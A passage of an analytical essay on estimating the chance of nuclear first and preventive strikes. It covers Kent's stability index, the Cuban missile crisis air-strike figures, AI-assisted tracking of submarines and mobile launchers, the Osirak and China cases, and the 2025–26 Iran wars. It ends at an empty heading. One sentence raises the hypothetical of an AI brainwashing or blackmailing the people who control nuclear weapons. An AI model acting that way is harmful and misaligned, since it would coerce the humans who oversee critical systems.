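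Since Kent set the cost of peace at zero, each ratio is a strike threshold, and the index is the product of the two sides' thresholds. The index is convenient for comparing forces, which is how he mostly used it, but estimating the chance that a rival will strike requires the rival's own ratio, because the product can hide a large difference between the two sides. Thresholds of 0.9 and 0.1 give an index of 0.09, and so do two thresholds of 0.3, but in the first case one government would attack on a slight suspicion while the other would attack only if it were nearly certain of being attacked.

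Some of the results surprised arms controllers. Kent and his colleagues judged the Soviet and American forces of the late 1980s fairly stable, but found that merely cutting the number of weapons might make them less stable, because the type of weapon and its basing mattered more. For instance, a treaty that removed submarines would make each side easier to disarm unless a larger share of the remaining weapons went to sea. In a memoir that RAND published in 2008, Kent recalled another finding, that some kinds of cheating on a treaty could be stabilising because an opponent cannot hit weapons that it knows about but cannot locate. His team had decided not to emphasise it.

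Kent also concluded that leaders should treat an early alert as stabilising, since submarines at sea and missiles out of garrison are harder to destroy. John Foster Dulles, however, worried in 1958 that the Soviets might mistake airborne bombers for an attack. Both may have been right, because dispersal raises the rival's threshold for striking but may also raise its estimate of the danger. In the table, a dispersal that lowers k from 0.99 to 0.9 lifts the threshold from 0.16 to 0.67, so it is worth doing unless it leads the rival to think an attack more likely than not. The risky period is while the dispersal is under way, when the rival has seen the movement and most of the weapons are still in reach.

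### Ninety per cent of the missiles in Cuba

On 21 October 1962, five days after President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, his military advisers briefed him on an air strike. *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), the official record published by Teaching American History, describes a plan for about 350 sorties against the launchers, the air defences near them and the fighter airfields. General Walter Sweeney presented the plan and was certain that it would succeed, but said that even in the best conditions it was unlikely to destroy every known missile. Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Kennedy, "The best we can offer you is to destroy 90% of the known missiles."

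The 90 per cent estimate covered only known missiles. American intelligence assumed that there were about 48 missiles on the island and had located about 30 of them. At that rate, the strike would have destroyed 27 missiles, or 56 per cent of the total, and left 21. The CIA thought that only 8 to 12 missiles were operational. If all of these were at known sites, and each had a separate 90 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance that at least one would survive was between 57 and 72 per cent.

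The crews of the operational missiles needed two and a half to four hours' notice to fire, including a final countdown of 20 to 40 minutes. They would have 10 minutes' warning of the first wave of American aircraft and 40 minutes' warning of the second, so a crew that had already finished its earlier preparations might launch between the two waves.

CIA director John McCone recorded a different version of the figure from the same meeting. McCone (1962), in *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense*, wrote that an air strike could not give absolute assurance of destroying all the missiles and that the advisers "indicated a 90 per cent probability". On that reading, the strike had a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all. On Taylor's, if each of the 30 located missiles had an independent 90 per cent chance of being hit, the chance of destroying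 them all was 4 per cent. Sweeney's remark that some known missiles would probably escape fits Taylor's version much better. But if someone at the meeting could record the wrong version, an estimator in Moscow relying on a leaked figure could easily have made the same mistake.

Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, instead of a strike, but told the military to be ready to attack on the Monday morning or at any time that week. He also agreed that an attack should probably include the Soviet fighters and light bombers on the island, which raised the plan to 500 sorties. According to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*, he wanted to "do the whole job" if he struck at all. The Joint Chiefs had similarly agreed on 16 October that they would rather do nothing than attack only the medium-range missiles, according to University of Virginia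 Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*.

Taylor and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had warned that any notice would very possibly lead the Soviets to move missiles to places the Americans did not know about. Kennedy announced the blockade first, accepting that a later strike would probably destroy less.

It is hard to tell how much the 90 per cent figure influenced President Kennedy. One of his advisers later recalled in Time that Kennedy asked Sweeney whether he was certain of getting all the missiles, which suggests he feared that even one would survive. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, compared the plan to Pearl Harbor and feared a Soviet military response that could end in general nuclear war. That second fear would have remained even if the strike had destroyed every missile in Cuba, because it could not touch the missiles and bombers in the Soviet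 Union. The generals added that one strike would have to lead to more, and then inevitably to an invasion, so the "other costs" were far larger than the 0.8 in the example.

With numbers like these, the threshold was high, and neither record of the meeting shows anyone arguing that a Soviet attack was coming. A Soviet analyst who knew all this would have been right to lower the estimated chance of an American strike but wrong to put it near zero. That afternoon Taylor told the other chiefs, "There will be no air strike, but it is in the offing."

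### Will AI make the weapons easier to find?

The weapons most likely to survive a strike are on submarines at sea and on trucks that move from one hiding place to another. If artificial intelligence (AI) made these easy to track, k would rise, and near the top of its range even a small rise could lower the threshold sharply. In the table, raising k from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the threshold from 0.67 to 0.16.

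In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, described the most plausible route to a disarming strike. Satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals already produce more data than human analysts can read. Governments have plenty of pictures of mobile launchers, some from military parades, to train software to recognise them. At sea, a program could combine faint traces from thousands of sensors and direct underwater drones to follow them up. Winter-Levy and Lalwani nevertheless doubt that any state could reach the near-certainty it would need. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses a single boat has probably failed.

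The political scientist James Fearon is more sceptical still. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that a disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear state needs thousands of uncertain steps to go right at about the same time, and that nobody can rehearse it against the real target. If a strike had 1,000 essential steps and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be 37 per cent. At 99.99 per cent each, it would be 90 per cent. An attacker could not tell those two cases apart without launching the strike, and a simulation's results would only reflect the assumptions built into it.

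This kind of doubt raises the threshold even when the attacker's best guess of k is high. Suppose a rival that dreads the first weapon believes that k is 0.99 but allows a one-in-five chance that it is 0.5. Its threshold is 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.31, almost double what it would be if the rival were sure that k was 0.99.

Fearon's other reasons concern how the target can respond. It can deploy more decoys. It can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and even a successful cyberattack on them would probably only delay retaliation, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. If its missiles look vulnerable, it can hide warheads on the seabed or smuggle them into the attacker's country. Russia's nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo, which Fearon thinks is partly a response to American missile defence, shows that states do look for such alternatives. He admits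 to having no answer if an AI could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, though he suspects that other problems would then be much more serious than nuclear war.

In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist argues that more data will not solve the attacker's problem. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review by Lin (2025), explains Geist's two reasons. Some of the data will be wrong because of faulty sensors or deliberate deception, and the attacker needs a theory of what to ignore, which cannot come from the data itself. Combining more readings into one consistent picture can also increase the computation required faster than anyone can add computers, so the answer may arrive too late to use.

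Lin accepts most of this but points to two gaps in the argument about computation. The mathematical result covers the worst possible case, and real searches may be easier. An approximate answer may also be good enough and much quicker to reach. This objection is fair for a tank battle but weaker for a disarming strike, where in the earlier example missing one weapon in ten leaves an 81 per cent chance that at least one arrives. Geist's argument from countermeasures seems stronger. A state knows its own launchers better than its enemy does and can test its tricks against its own sensors, whereas the attacker has to plan without knowing which tricks it will meet. Geist expects AI to be more useful to the side that is hiding. Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of the book, notes Geist's observation that mobility and ambiguity have kept defeating detection despite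 much better sensors.

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a post by the blogger pimpale, makes the best case that a strike could disarm a rival. It assumes a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrison and their bombers and most of their submarines at known bases. The attacker then has to find only a handful of submarines and hit everything else before the order to retaliate goes out. Missiles fired from close offshore could arrive in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and respond. Missile defences would intercept whatever the rival still managed to launch. The United States could not do this with its current 44 interceptors, each of which has a 55 per cent chance of a hit. The post argues that AI could cut costs so far that a superpower could afford thousands of interceptors on the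 ground and about 100,000 in orbit. It estimates that a superpower with a sufficient lead in AI would have a usable capability in two to five years.

Defenders would develop countermeasures, but pimpale expects the leader in AI to defeat these faster than defenders can invent them. The post also has some historical support. It cites a secret 1983 American study that found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos, at a time when the US Navy could track almost all Soviet missile submarines.

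Its scenario is set in the mid-2030s and assumes that AI can do most computer programming by then. If so, software is unlikely to hold such a project back. Building factories, launching rockets and running tests would take much longer, and Pimpale concedes that experiments would eventually limit the pace however capable the AI became.

Missile defence is the most worrying part of the scheme because it lowers the threshold even if the attacker finds no more of the rival's submarines. Suppose k stays at 0.9 and a defence can stop nine in ten retaliating weapons, but a full first strike by the rival would still overwhelm it. The threshold then falls from 0.67 to 0.16, the same as if k had risen to 0.99. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide defences on either side would generally erode stability for this reason.

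In an invented case from Kent's memoir, each superpower has defences that can stop 3,800 warheads. If the United States strikes first, none of its warheads reaches a Soviet silo, and 3,200 Soviet warheads get through in reply. If the Soviet Union strikes first, it destroys enough American missiles to leave 3,800 warheads for the reply, and its defences stop them all. The Soviet Union can escape destruction only by striking first.

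Even so, a peacetime strike fits badly with the usual motives for striking first. The rival's weapons are easiest to hit when it is relaxed, but the attacker then has little reason to fear an attack. In a crisis that fear grows, but by then submarines are leaving port and launchers are on the road, so k falls as q rises. A government that struck out of the blue would mostly be seeking dominance or acting on a fear about the distant future. Ellsberg's formula covers this case, since a large enough prize makes F smaller than the cost of peace. Fearon thinks few leaders would ever consider the prize worth the risk, though he accepts that nobody can rule out a reckless one. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that a president might not believe advisers who claimed to have located every Chinese weapon.

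On balance, the sceptics have the better case for large, varied arsenals whose owners react in time. The opposing case is considerably stronger for a state with a couple of dozen warheads, a few roads and no submarines, because a modest improvement in tracking could expose most of its force and it has fewer ways to respond. An estimator working for such a state should give more weight to a high k and allow for a rival that overrates its own technology. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, points out that stability depends on what decision-makers believe a technology can do, whether or not they are right.

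Nobody can put 100,000 interceptors into orbit unnoticed, and a target that sees the launches would have years to add weapons or change how it bases them. But better software for reading data that a government already collects would leave no such trace, as Winter-Levy warned. The rival's k could therefore rise unnoticed between estimates, so the estimator should use a range of values for k and raise the upper end as AI improves.

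## How long the damage lasts

Ellsberg's formula leaves out the target's recovery. Most targets can start again, so a preventive attacker usually gains only a delay, called the setback. The estimator can give the setback a range of values, as she did for k. She also has to judge how likely the target is to keep building, because an attack may make its leaders more or less determined to do so.

### What survives an attack

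A nuclear programme consists of buildings, machines, bomb material and people who know how to use them. Buildings are the easiest part to hit. Even so, Johnson (1964), in *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, a top-secret study for the US State Department, judged that it would take a relatively heavy non-nuclear air attack to wreck China's plants so badly that they had to be rebuilt almost from scratch.

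Equipment can survive a strike that destroys the building around it. After Israel bombed Osirak, Iraq planned a secret reactor that would reuse heat exchangers, pumps and generators from the wreck, according to *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005). Iraq also still had several kilograms of enriched uranium. Soviet intelligence officers then taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their plants, and to design new buildings with walls that would blow away in an explosion, leaving the frame standing for quick repair. A second attack would therefore have achieved less than the first.

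Knowledge is the hardest part of a weapons program to destroy. Johnson thought that a lasting effect on China would require attacks on its research laboratories, and probably on its scientists and engineers. The laboratories need not look different from other buildings, so they could not be found in photographs, and killing the scientists would be even harder to justify politically than bombing a reactor. He added that once China had tested a bomb, it would have "mastered the nuclear art" and could rebuild whatever it lost.

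The setback should therefore shrink as a programme advances. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer makes this argument in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief from International Security, and extends it to the target's motives. A state at an early stage may find starting again too costly and have trouble finding foreign suppliers. A state that can already make its own bomb material will rebuild faster, and it has officials and scientists with a stake in doing so. She suggests that attacks tend to reduce the danger from states at an early stage, have mixed effects on those in the middle, and may increase the danger from the most advanced. She offers this as a hypothesis and counts only three limited attacks on nuclear sites that could test it (Norway in 1942–43, Osirak and al-Kibar). Iran's recovery since the strikes of 2025 and 2026 will add to that evidence.

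### Ten years with and without a strike

Suppose a government is thinking of attacking a target that has no bomb yet, and looks ten years ahead. Without a strike, the target has a 40 per cent chance of building a bomb. If it builds one, the bomb is ready at the end of year 1 and the target is armed for the remaining nine years. The expected number of armed years is 0.4 × 9 = 3.6.

A strike would delay the bomb by two years, so the target could be armed for at most seven of the ten years. But it would also convince some of the target's leaders that they need a deterrent, raising the chance that the target builds one to 70 per cent. The expected number of armed years would then be 0.7 × 7 = 4.9, which is 1.3 more than without the strike.

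The strike shortens the expected armed period only if the chance of building afterwards stays below 3.6 divided by 7, or about 51 per cent. The table gives the results for other setbacks, to compare with 3.6 years without a strike.

| Chance that the target builds after the strike | Setback of 1 year | Setback of 2 years | Setback of 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (no change) | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
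| 50% | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 5.6 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| Break-even chance | 45% | 51% | 72% |

The result depends heavily on how likely the target was to build before the strike. If it was almost certain to, a strike can hardly strengthen its resolve, and any delay is a gain. With a two-year setback, a strike is a gain whenever the original chance was above seven in nine, or 78 per cent. A strike is most likely to backfire against a target that has not made up its mind. An attacker that wrongly thinks the target has already decided to build will mistake a loss for a gain, and may strike for that reason.

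Whether a strike seems worthwhile also depends on how far ahead the attacker's leaders look. If they look only five years ahead, the expected armed period is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 years without a strike and 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 years with one, so the strike seems worthwhile. In this example, the same is true for any horizon shorter than five years and eight months. A prime minister who expects to leave office in three years may therefore reach a different answer from a general staff that plans for twenty.

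Advocates of strikes often reply that a delay gives something else time to end the programme, such as a change of regime, a treaty or another war. Suppose such an event might occur in year 2 and would stop only a state without a bomb. In the example, the target would already have a bomb by then unless the attacker had struck, so the strike reduces the armed period if the chance of the event is above 1 − 3.6 / 4.9, or about 27 per cent. That is a high chance for a single year, but leaders who believe that the target's government is about to fall might accept that estimate.

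They may also expect to strike again. A second strike that added another two years of delay would reduce the expected armed period to 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 years, slightly better than never striking. If the target had moved its plants underground by then and the second strike added only one year, the expected armed period would be 4.2 years.

### Osirak after 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israel destroyed a reactor that France had agreed in 1975 to sell Iraq and that had not yet started operating. In 2002 Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said the attack had set Iraq back by as much as 15 years. Reiter thinks the raid gained Israel very little, mainly because the reactor was a poor way to get a bomb.

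The Osirak reactor could have made about 1 kilogram of plutonium a year by the CIA's estimate, 2 by Iraq's, 4 by France's and 8 by Israel's. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms. Iraq could have had enough for one bomb in under eight months by the Israeli estimate, but would have needed five years by the CIA's. So Israeli and American officials could have agreed about Saddam Hussein's intentions and still disagreed about how urgent a strike was.

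All of these estimates assume that nobody would have stopped Iraq. French technicians worked at the reactor all the time, and making enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of radioactive rods weighing up to 20 kilograms each. It would also have used far more fuel than normal research, and France controlled the supply. Roger Richter, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, was among those who argued that Iraq could have evaded its checks. Iraq had kept the agency's inspectors out for a few months in 1980 by saying that an Iranian raid had made the site unsafe. But some French technicians stayed throughout, and the agency later accounted for all the fuel. Reiter's argument is stronger, though it depends on France caring more about preventing the spread of nuclear weapons than about keeping a valuable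 customer.

In 1979 Saddam Hussein had imprisoned Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist. After the raid he released Jafar and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while Jafar's staff worked on enriching uranium at sites the inspectors did not visit. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) reproduces a passage from the American weapons inspectors' later report on Iraq, which also attributes the more clandestine enrichment programme to the loss of the reactor and Iraq's failure to replace it.

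Historians disagree about how committed Iraq already was to building a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, concludes that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Her policy brief adds that Iraq meant the reactor to give its scientists experience they could later use in a better one, free of inspections. Reiter writes that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, but his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whom several others who knew the programme accuse of exaggeration. In the ten-year example, the two accounts would give different chances of Iraq building a bomb without a strike, but both would give a higher chance after one.

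The best case for the raid is consistent with much of this. Braut-Hegghammer herself finds that losing the reactor forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The analyst Jeremy Tamsett argues that Iraq could not overcome this route's problems in time. Kenneth Pollack, a former official on the US National Security Council, argues that the raid only set Iraq back, but that this kept Saddam from having a bomb by the 1991 Gulf War. He credits the sanctions and inspections after the war with preventing Saddam from ever getting one.

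The war did come just in time. In August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected them to be ready in 1993 or 1994. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimates that Iraq would have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995. But Pollack's argument requires that Iraq would have had a bomb before 1991 if Israel had left the reactor alone, which seems unlikely. Inspections were one obstacle. Reiter also points out that by 1991 Iraqi scientists had not solved several design problems common to uranium and plutonium bombs. Scientists who had plutonium might have worked on these problems sooner, so his point weakens Pollack's argument but doesn't settle the question.

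Even if Pollack is right about the outcome, the Israelis who planned the 1981 raid could not have known that Iraq would invade Kuwait nine years later and lose the war that followed. They could count only on the chance that something similar would happen. A government that takes Osirak as proof that a short setback is enough is treating a lucky event as if it had been likely. Forecasters should expect some governments to make this mistake. Reiter notes that in late 2004 both American and Israeli officials cited the raid's success while they considered attacking Iran.

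### What Washington expected from a strike on China

American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme and asked how long the damage would last. They never attacked, but many of their papers are now public. In January 1963 President Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy told the CIA's director that the president thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable". Kennedy hoped for Soviet help, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest when Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman raised the matter in Moscow in July. On 31 July the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to plan a conventional air attack that would cause the "severest impact and delay" to China's programme. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reports that the chiefs delivered a plan in December. It required a very large number of sorties, which is probably why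 the chiefs also proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

Officials also considered sending saboteurs from Taiwan. Johnson reported that a hundred-man team might overwhelm the guards at one plant and disable key equipment before the defenders killed them, but would have great difficulty destroying the plant. Other teams would have to hit the remaining plants at the same time, because China would greatly increase security after the first raid.

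His study estimated that any of these attacks would set China back "perhaps four to five" years at best. Unless the United States used that time to change the situation in Asia, it would then have to decide whether to attack again in worse conditions. Burr and Richelson add that Johnson expected China to rebuild, probably underground and behind stronger air defences.

Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official and the main advocate of a strike, did not expect a longer delay. At a planning lunch on 17 September 1964, he argued that a limited non-nuclear attack on two plants would gain two to five years, according to a memorandum to Bundy from Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff. Rowen also believed that the attack would deter China from rebuilding. Johnson replied that a single attack would only cause some delay and that repeating it two or three times would be very difficult. Their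 estimates of the setback overlapped, so they disagreed mainly about what China would do afterwards, and neither had direct evidence of that.

The ten-year example favours Rowen when applied to China. McCone (1964), in *Memorandum for the Record*, noted after a lunch on 15 September that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, regarded a Chinese test as inevitable. If a Chinese bomb is treated as certain, with or without a strike, and again arrives at the end of year 1, a setback of four to five years cuts the armed period from nine years to four or five. Yet the United States did not attack, which shows that the length of a setback can matter little when leaders think the danger tolerable or the consequences of a strike too serious.

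Johnson thought the danger was tolerable. He argued that American nuclear superiority would keep China cautious, and that even a modest Chinese arsenal would not justify "great political costs or high military risks". He also expected an attack to do heavy political damage, because unless China had committed aggression, much of the world would see it as an attempt by a white nation to keep non-white countries weak. He thought China might also retaliate against Taiwan.

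Officials were not sure they knew which sites to bomb. The July 1963 intelligence estimate, the State Department's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), said that gaps in the evidence kept analysts from judging the current state of the programme. Johnson asked how the world would react to a "half-finished U.S. effort" if China kept producing weapons at sites the bombers had missed.

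Domestic politics also weighed against a strike, since President Lyndon Johnson faced an election in November 1964 and wanted to avoid a confrontation. He met his senior advisers on 15 September. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) summarises Bundy's record of the meeting, at which the advisers opposed an unprovoked attack by the United States alone but saw possibilities for joint action with the Soviet Union. Moscow remained unresponsive, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October. The Soviet Union had its own reasons to threaten China's programme in 1969, when China already had nuclear weapons.

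The doubts about intelligence turned out to be justified. American analysts thought that a plant at Baotou held a plutonium reactor and that the uranium plant at Lanzhou was unfinished, but Baotou made components for nuclear fuel, and Lanzhou had produced its first satisfactory bomb-grade uranium by mid-January 1964. The Americans were startled to learn that the October bomb had used uranium, and *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) describes how they struggled to explain where the uranium had come from.

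Chinese workers had assembled that bomb, including its core, on 19 August. Rowen proposed his attack four weeks later, almost certainly too late to prevent the test. The attack might still have delayed the bombs that followed, because Lanzhou was on the target list and China's real plutonium reactor, at Jiuquan, was not yet running. An attack on Baotou alone would have delayed them much less.

Some officials later thought that Johnson had undervalued the delay. In Rathjens (1964), *Destruction of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, written that December, George Rathjens of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency accepted that the delay would last at most four or five years. But he argued that Johnson had underestimated the danger more than ten years ahead, when even a weak power could inflict unacceptable damage on a strong one. In a footnote he regretted that most official estimates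 covered no more than ten years. He also thought Johnson had ignored the chance that destroying China's plants would discourage other countries from building their own bombs.

Rathjens's objection shows a weakness in the armed-years measure, which counts a year with two bombs the same as a year with two hundred. Delaying an arsenal's whole growth by five years is worth more than the count suggests if the later years are the dangerous ones, but less if the target uses the delay to build better-hidden plants and then expands faster, as Iraq planned to.

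### How the rival judges recovery

The estimator probably has a better figure for the setback than the rival does, but her forecast depends on the rival's. These questions help to reconstruct it:

1. How long does the rival think the setback would be, and what does its figure cover? Two to five years for a pair of plants is a different claim from two to five years for a whole programme.
2. Does it expect an attack to discourage rebuilding or to make it more determined? If its leaders think that a strike would cut the chance of a bomb from 40 to 30 per cent, a two-year setback lowers the expected armed period from 3.6 years to 2.1. If they think that the chance would rise to 70 per cent, the same setback raises it to 4.9. Speeches and memoirs about past strikes may show which view they hold.
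3. Does it believe that the target has already decided to build a bomb? Leaders who are certain of this have little reason to worry about provoking it.
4. How far ahead do its leaders look, and do they fear the first bomb or the large arsenal that might follow?
5. What do they expect to happen during the delay? Johnson could suggest only that the United States might strengthen its Asian allies or isolate China through disarmament talks, and he doubted that talks alone would stop China. A rival that expects the target's government to fall will value the same delay much more.
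6. Does it plan to attack again, and would its aircraft still be able to reach the sites? A government that regards strikes as regular maintenance can accept a short setback each time.
7. Would it know whether the strike had worked? Johnson warned that China might make superficial repairs to a damaged reactor so that photographs could not show whether it was out of action. A rival that expects to be left guessing may hesitate, or it may plan a larger attack to be sure.

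Some of the answers may make a strike more likely and others less likely. A rival that expects a strike to set the target back only a year, but also expects a coup in the target's capital within that year, could be more likely to strike than one that expects a five-year setback and has no plan for using the time. The estimator should therefore work out a few complete versions of the rival's reasoning and give each a probability, instead of averaging the answers to the separate questions.

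Her government can influence some of these answers. If it disperses its plants and lets the rival know, the rival should expect a shorter setback and have less reason to attack. Secret dispersal has no such effect until the rival discovers it, and the discovery may persuade the rival that the government has already decided to build a bomb.

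## The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, went to war with Iran eight months later, and now talk openly about striking again. An analyst in Tehran had to estimate the chance of an attack before each war and must do so again now. She can apply the steps described so far to these events, starting with the order in which they happened.

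### From a twelve-day war to a blockade

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and Iran then cancelled an upcoming visit by IAEA inspectors to a plant at Isfahan. American forces joined the war on 22 June and hit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The war lasted twelve days.

On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States began a much larger war. Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, with the help of American intelligence, and US forces had hit more than 1,000 targets by the end of the next day. Iran and the United States were negotiating at the time, and the mediator, Oman, thought the talks were still promising.

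The ceasefires did not last. ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) gives the dates. A two-week truce began on 7 April, and President Trump later extended it indefinitely, although the US Navy was by then blockading Iran's ports. On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum that ended the blockade, reopened the Strait of Hormuz and allowed 60 days to settle the future of Iran's nuclear programme. Within three weeks Iran was attacking merchant ships in the strait, and US forces had bombed Iran on two consecutive nights, hitting 90 targets on the second. Trump declared the deal "over" on 8 July. *The Iran peace deal expires* (MacCammon, 2026) notes that it had formally expired by 20 August.

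In early December 2026 neither side had given way. CBS News' *Live Updates* for 4 December quotes Iran's top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, saying the strait would stay closed until the other side met seven conditions. The United States, which says the shipping lanes are open, had turned back or diverted 163 vessels under a renewed blockade. The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 282* reports that on 5 December Iran's Revolutionary Guards said explosions had hit five more tankers, and the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran was ready for either diplomacy or more fighting. On 4 December Trump had said new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had formed a new government. The Associated Press reported that the outgoing prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been a "step away" from ordering them but held off because Washington would not support him, a report his office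 called "total fake news".

A better question for an analyst now is whether Israeli or American aircraft or missiles will hit Natanz, Fordow, Isfahan or the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, a site near Natanz, before 1 March 2027. Asking whether the United States will attack Iran is not useful, because American forces are already shooting at Iranian missiles and drones around the strait. Asking whether anyone will hit an Iranian nuclear site is too loose. In July an American projectile struck a fishing pier in the area around the Bushehr nuclear power plant, and people could disagree about whether that counts.

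The 36 per cent base rate came from states that were not yet at war, so a closer comparison is with attackers that had already hit a nuclear programme once. Israel did not bomb another nuclear site in Iraq after 1981 or in Syria after 2007, but Israel and the United States both struck Iran again within nine months. That makes two repeat attacks in four cases, or one in three if the allies' decision counts once. The sample is tiny, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. Syria's programme seems to have ended with its reactor and Iraq continued its programme in secret, whereas everyone knew that much of Iran's had survived. A roughly 50 per cent chance of another attack over a year or so seems a reasonable starting estimate.

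### The two reasons Rubio gave

On 2 March 2026 Marco Rubio gave reporters two reasons for the war, one of them pre-emptive. He said Washington knew that Israel was going to attack and that Iran would respond by attacking American forces. If the United States waited for Iran's attack, he said, it "would suffer higher casualties". NDTV (2026) reports him saying that Iran had told its field commanders to respond automatically.

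The other reason was preventive. Rubio said that in "about a year or a year and a half" Iran would cross a "line of immunity", when it would have so many short-range missiles and drones that nobody could do anything about its other activities. All Israel News' *Secretary Rubio* (2026) reports him saying that Iran was making over 100 missiles a month by some estimates, while the other side could build six or seven interceptors. At those rates, Iran would have added 1,200 to 1,800 missiles in that time, and its opponents about 70 to 130 interceptors. The comparison leaves out the missiles that air strikes would destroy before launch, but comparisons like this make leaders feel they are running out of time to act.

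The pre-emptive reason for striking depends on the chance that Israel would attack, multiplied by the chance that Iran would then hit American forces. If the first was 95 per cent and the second 90 per cent, the chance of being hit was about 86 per cent. If going first would cut American losses by a quarter, the strike threshold was 75 per cent, so striking was the better choice under the formula. But Washington had some control over the first probability. If a firm refusal of support would have lowered it to 40 per cent, the chance of being hit would have fallen to 36 per cent, and waiting would have been the better choice.

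The main question is how far Washington could have restrained Israel. Just Security objected that the two governments had planned the attack together, which implies that the United States helped create the danger it cited. If the report about Netanyahu in December is right, American support was still decisive nine months later. Rubio's defenders could answer that Israel had attacked without American aircraft in June 2025 and might have done so again.

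The second number is also open to doubt. In June 2025 Iran did not attack American bases during the nine days when Israel fought alone, and fired on one only after the United States joined in. Rubio pointed out that Iran's missile forces had begun preparing to launch within an hour of the first attack in 2026, but the United States and Israel carried out that attack together, so it doesn't show what Iran would have done if Israel had acted alone. The reasons for a high number are the automatic orders and the likelihood that Iran would react more violently to the killing of its leader than to anything Israel did in 2025.

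Nobody showed that Iran was about to attack unprovoked. On the first day of the war, senior officials told reporters there were signs that Iran might strike American forces, "perhaps preemptively". A day later, officials briefing congressional staff acknowledged that they had no intelligence of such a plan, two people told Reuters (Bangor Daily News, 2026). The briefers did call Iran's missiles and allied militias an imminent threat. Araghchi replied to Rubio that the United States had entered "a war of choice on behalf of Israel".

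Other officials gave other preventive reasons. Trump stressed nuclear weapons and said Iran's missiles could "soon" reach the United States. *Assessing Trump's Claims on Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities* (2026), an article by the American fact-checking site FactCheck.org, quotes Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, who saw a medium- to long-term risk but no imminent nuclear threat. The article also describes a confusion that a well-worded question would have avoided. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, had written that Iran could develop a usable long-range missile by 2035 if it chose to. Many people read this as a forecast that the first missile was ten years away. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, pointed out that the agency had been asked what the threat would look like in 2035, when a planned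 American missile shield would be working. He thought a first missile would take at least two to three years.

Netanyahu gave a shorter deadline than Rubio, saying that Iran's missile and nuclear programmes would be "immune within months". If Israel could start a war and draw the United States in, the analyst in Tehran should have planned for the Israeli deadline even if she thought the American one was more realistic.

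Rubio also said that the operation had to happen "no matter what". If we take him at his word, the preventive reason was enough to justify a war, and the expected Israeli attack only determined the date. It is useful to split the estimate in the same way. Slow signs, such as missile production, help predict whether the United States will attack at all, and fast signs, such as Israeli preparations, help predict in which week. An analyst who watched only the nuclear sites in February 2026 would have seen little activity there, but would have been wrong to conclude that an attack was unlikely.

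### How far the strikes set Iran back

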